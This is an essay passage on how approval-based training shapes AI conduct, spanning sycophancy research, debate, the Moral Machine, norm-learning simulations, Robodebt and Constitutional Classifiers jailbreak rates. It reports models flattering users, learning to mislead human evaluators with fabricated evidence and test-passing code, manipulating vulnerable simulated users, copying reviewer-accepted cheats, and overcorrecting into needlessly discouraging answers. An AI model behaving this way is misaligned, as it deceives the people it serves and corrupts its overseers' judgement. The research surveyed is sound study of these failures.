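So approval can't be the whole explanation. But OpenAI had added live ratings from people using a chatbot, and Yang and colleagues did not study that kind of approval. The developers of Tülu 3, one of the three models in the study, had mostly used GPT-4o instead of human raters to choose between answers. Preference training may increase flattery only a little in such a model, but much more when the people being flattered supply the ratings.

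What people reward also depends on who they are and what they are asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that in each of three large collections of human choices between answers, people chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often. The gap was 10.6 points in one collection and 1.5 in another. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right.

The collections differed sharply over moral claims that deserved correction. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing answers from different models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, participants favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Training on Chatbot Arena could therefore teach a model to endorse bad moral claims, while training on Community Alignment might not.

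Replacing the human judges with an AI does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small model under instructions that emphasised each of 20 values and under instructions that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasised the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

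### Written standards and later judgements

Anthropic tried to reduce flattery by having Claude, rather than users, grade answers. It made up conversations about relationships in which the user pressed Claude in ways that had previously made it give in. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training, because much else changed between the two models.

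A written standard can also make a model overcorrect for sycophancy. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, ones that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Users are well placed to notice that fault, so a developer has reason to keep listening to them even if their ratings no longer determine the reward.

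Another remedy is to ask for people's approval after they have seen what the advice led to. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, that it was changing its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a version of this question in *RLHS* (2025), using an AI system that advised shoppers. When they trained it on ratings given straight after the conversation, it learned to please customers with misleading claims about products, and customers made worse purchases. When raters first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, the system learned to give more useful advice.

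Later approval is a better test of advice about televisions than of advice about marriages. A shopper finds out within days whether the television has the feature she wanted. Someone who leaves her husband on a chatbot's advice may wait years to learn how it turns out, and will never learn what would have happened if she had stayed. She may also defend the decision because she made it.

### Wrong answers that convince people

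People can often recognise flattery if they look for it. A harder problem arises when the judges try to be accurate but the machine gets better at misleading them, as Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used standard methods to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct.

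After the models were trained, people accepted more of their outputs, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had told either model to mislead anyone, the question-answering model had learned to make up or select evidence for its answer. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests a person was likely to try.

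Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and reviewers approve of 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve of 65% of all its answers, and 69% of those are right. If training leads reviewers to approve of 64% of the wrong answers and changes nothing else, they approve of 77% of all its answers, but only 58% of those are right. A developer who looked only at approval would think the model had clearly improved.

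Those models are now old and were small even then, but later experiments found related problems. In a study published a few months later, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were like this, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest, so a check on average users would have missed the manipulation. Mistakes by AI reviewers also matter. In Vaid's experiments, the agents readily copied a cheat that a reviewer had accepted.

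One remedy is to give judges better information. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the human judge could not read. The models could quote the story, and software checked the quotations. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges, presumably because each debater also got better at exposing the other's mistakes.

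Khan's team could measure this because each question had a known right answer. If two models debated whether a care robot should tell a daughter about her mother's fall, the researchers could record which side won but would have no answer key to check the result against. Debate can still help with the factual part, such as whether such a fall often causes internal bleeding. A community that gets those facts right removes one source of error from its moral judgement.

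### Forty million votes on whom a car should kill

Informed and honest judges may still disagree because they belong to different communities. The largest attempt to record such differences is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT opened in 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, reports the results from about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

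Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consisted largely of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the Southern one. The Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for people over pets than the other two.

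If these votes determined right conduct, the same action by a car could be right in Lima and wrong in Tokyo. Pooling the votes would avoid this but would favour the views of people who had visited the website, many of whom were young, male and university-educated.

Critics object that the votes are not carefully considered moral judgements, because a visitor could finish a session of 13 dilemmas in a few minutes without giving a reason for any choice or hearing anyone else's. The dilemmas are also very unlike ordinary driving. A real car has no information about which pedestrian is a doctor or whether a swerve is certain to kill someone, and it much more often has to decide how much room to leave a cyclist.

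Forcing people to choose may have created some of the preferences. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) asked similar questions but added the option of treating both groups equally, most people chose to ignore features such as age, sex and social status. Someone who picks the child when forced to choose does not necessarily want cars to rank people by age.

Awad and colleagues wanted policymakers to know which rules the public might resist, and had not proposed that governments simply adopt the winning answers. Snap reactions are useful for anticipating resistance, since people also react quickly to news of a crash.

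Some evidence suggests that a better procedure changes what people choose. Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) used the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people choose principles without knowing their own position. Their 2,508 participants played a game in which an AI assistant could either help the worst-off player or increase the group's total harvest. Those who didn't know their place in the game more often told the assistant to help the worst-off, and they were more likely to stand by their choice after learning how it affected them. The veil made their judgements more impartial and stable, although a stable judgement can still be wrong. The study also does not show whether people in Lima and Tokyo would come to agree if they deliberated in this way.

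### A taboo on harmless berries

A whole community may agree on and enforce a rule that does nobody any direct good. Raphael Köster and colleagues studied such a rule in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their simulated agents gathered berries, and one kind was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so the agents had trouble learning what had made them ill.

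In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it got a visible mark, and the others earned points for punishing marked agents and lost points for punishing unmarked ones. Punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects, so agents in these groups learned to avoid the berry better than agents in groups without a taboo.

Other groups had a second taboo, on a berry that was safe to eat. These groups did better overall, even though they gave up good food and punished each other for eating it. The extra rule gave the agents more practice at spotting and punishing violations, and once enforcement was reliable, they learned to comply with the useful rule as well.

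A machine that learned only from the punishments could not tell the two rules apart. The last row below is a hypothetical rule that Köster and colleagues did not test:

| Taboo food | How others treat an agent that eats it | What the food does |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous berry | They punish it | Makes it ill later |
| Harmless berry | They punish it | Feeds it |
| The only food that prevents a disease | They punish it | Keeps it healthy |

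The middle column is the same in every row, so more data of the same kind would only increase the machine's confidence that the community punishes all three. Finding out which rule is harmful requires the information in the last column.

Examining one berry isn't enough either, because the taboo on the harmless berry helped indirectly. A developer would have to compare whole groups with and without the rule, which is easy in a simulation. A town could suspend a rule about care robots in half its districts and compare what happens to patients, but residents would need to agree on which results count as harm, and those who want to keep the rule may disagree with those who live under it.

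### Reasons, appeals and fixed limits

Publishing reasons could help a community spot a bad rule. If residents have to explain why a robot may not do something, others can check a reason such as "the berry is poisonous", but not "we have always punished this". A machine's own explanations may not help people judge it. In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Reasons seem most useful when someone independent has the time and motive to check them.

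People harmed by a decision have a motive to challenge it, which is a good argument for letting them appeal. But an appeal can help the person who brings it without correcting the system, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was automated but did not learn. From 2016 the government calculated debts for people on benefits by averaging their annual income over the year, which gave wrong results for anyone whose earnings varied. In 2017 a tribunal member began ruling that such averages could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions. The government did not appeal against them, but kept using the same calculation on everyone else until a court case in 2019. To correct a machine that learns from approval, a successful appeal would likewise have to change the training or the rules as well as the one decision.

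Other protections don't depend on anyone complaining. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government said that in an unavoidable accident, a self-driving car must not choose between people by age or sex. Under that rule, the millions of votes for sparing the young would make no difference. Such a limit is stricter than a heavy weight on good conduct, which enough approval can still outweigh. In the example of the frank and flattering answers, a developer could refuse to reward any answer that scored below 0.7 for everything except user ratings. The flattering answer would then lose however much users liked it.

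Developers have tested whether such limits hold. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers added filters, trained on written rules, to block help with dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. In an automated test, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. This is good evidence that a developer can make a limit hard to override, but it is not evidence that the limit blocks the right things.

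Few people would object to a ban on helping with chemical weapons. But the people who set a limit can also protect their own wrongs from reform. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress prohibit the import of enslaved people.
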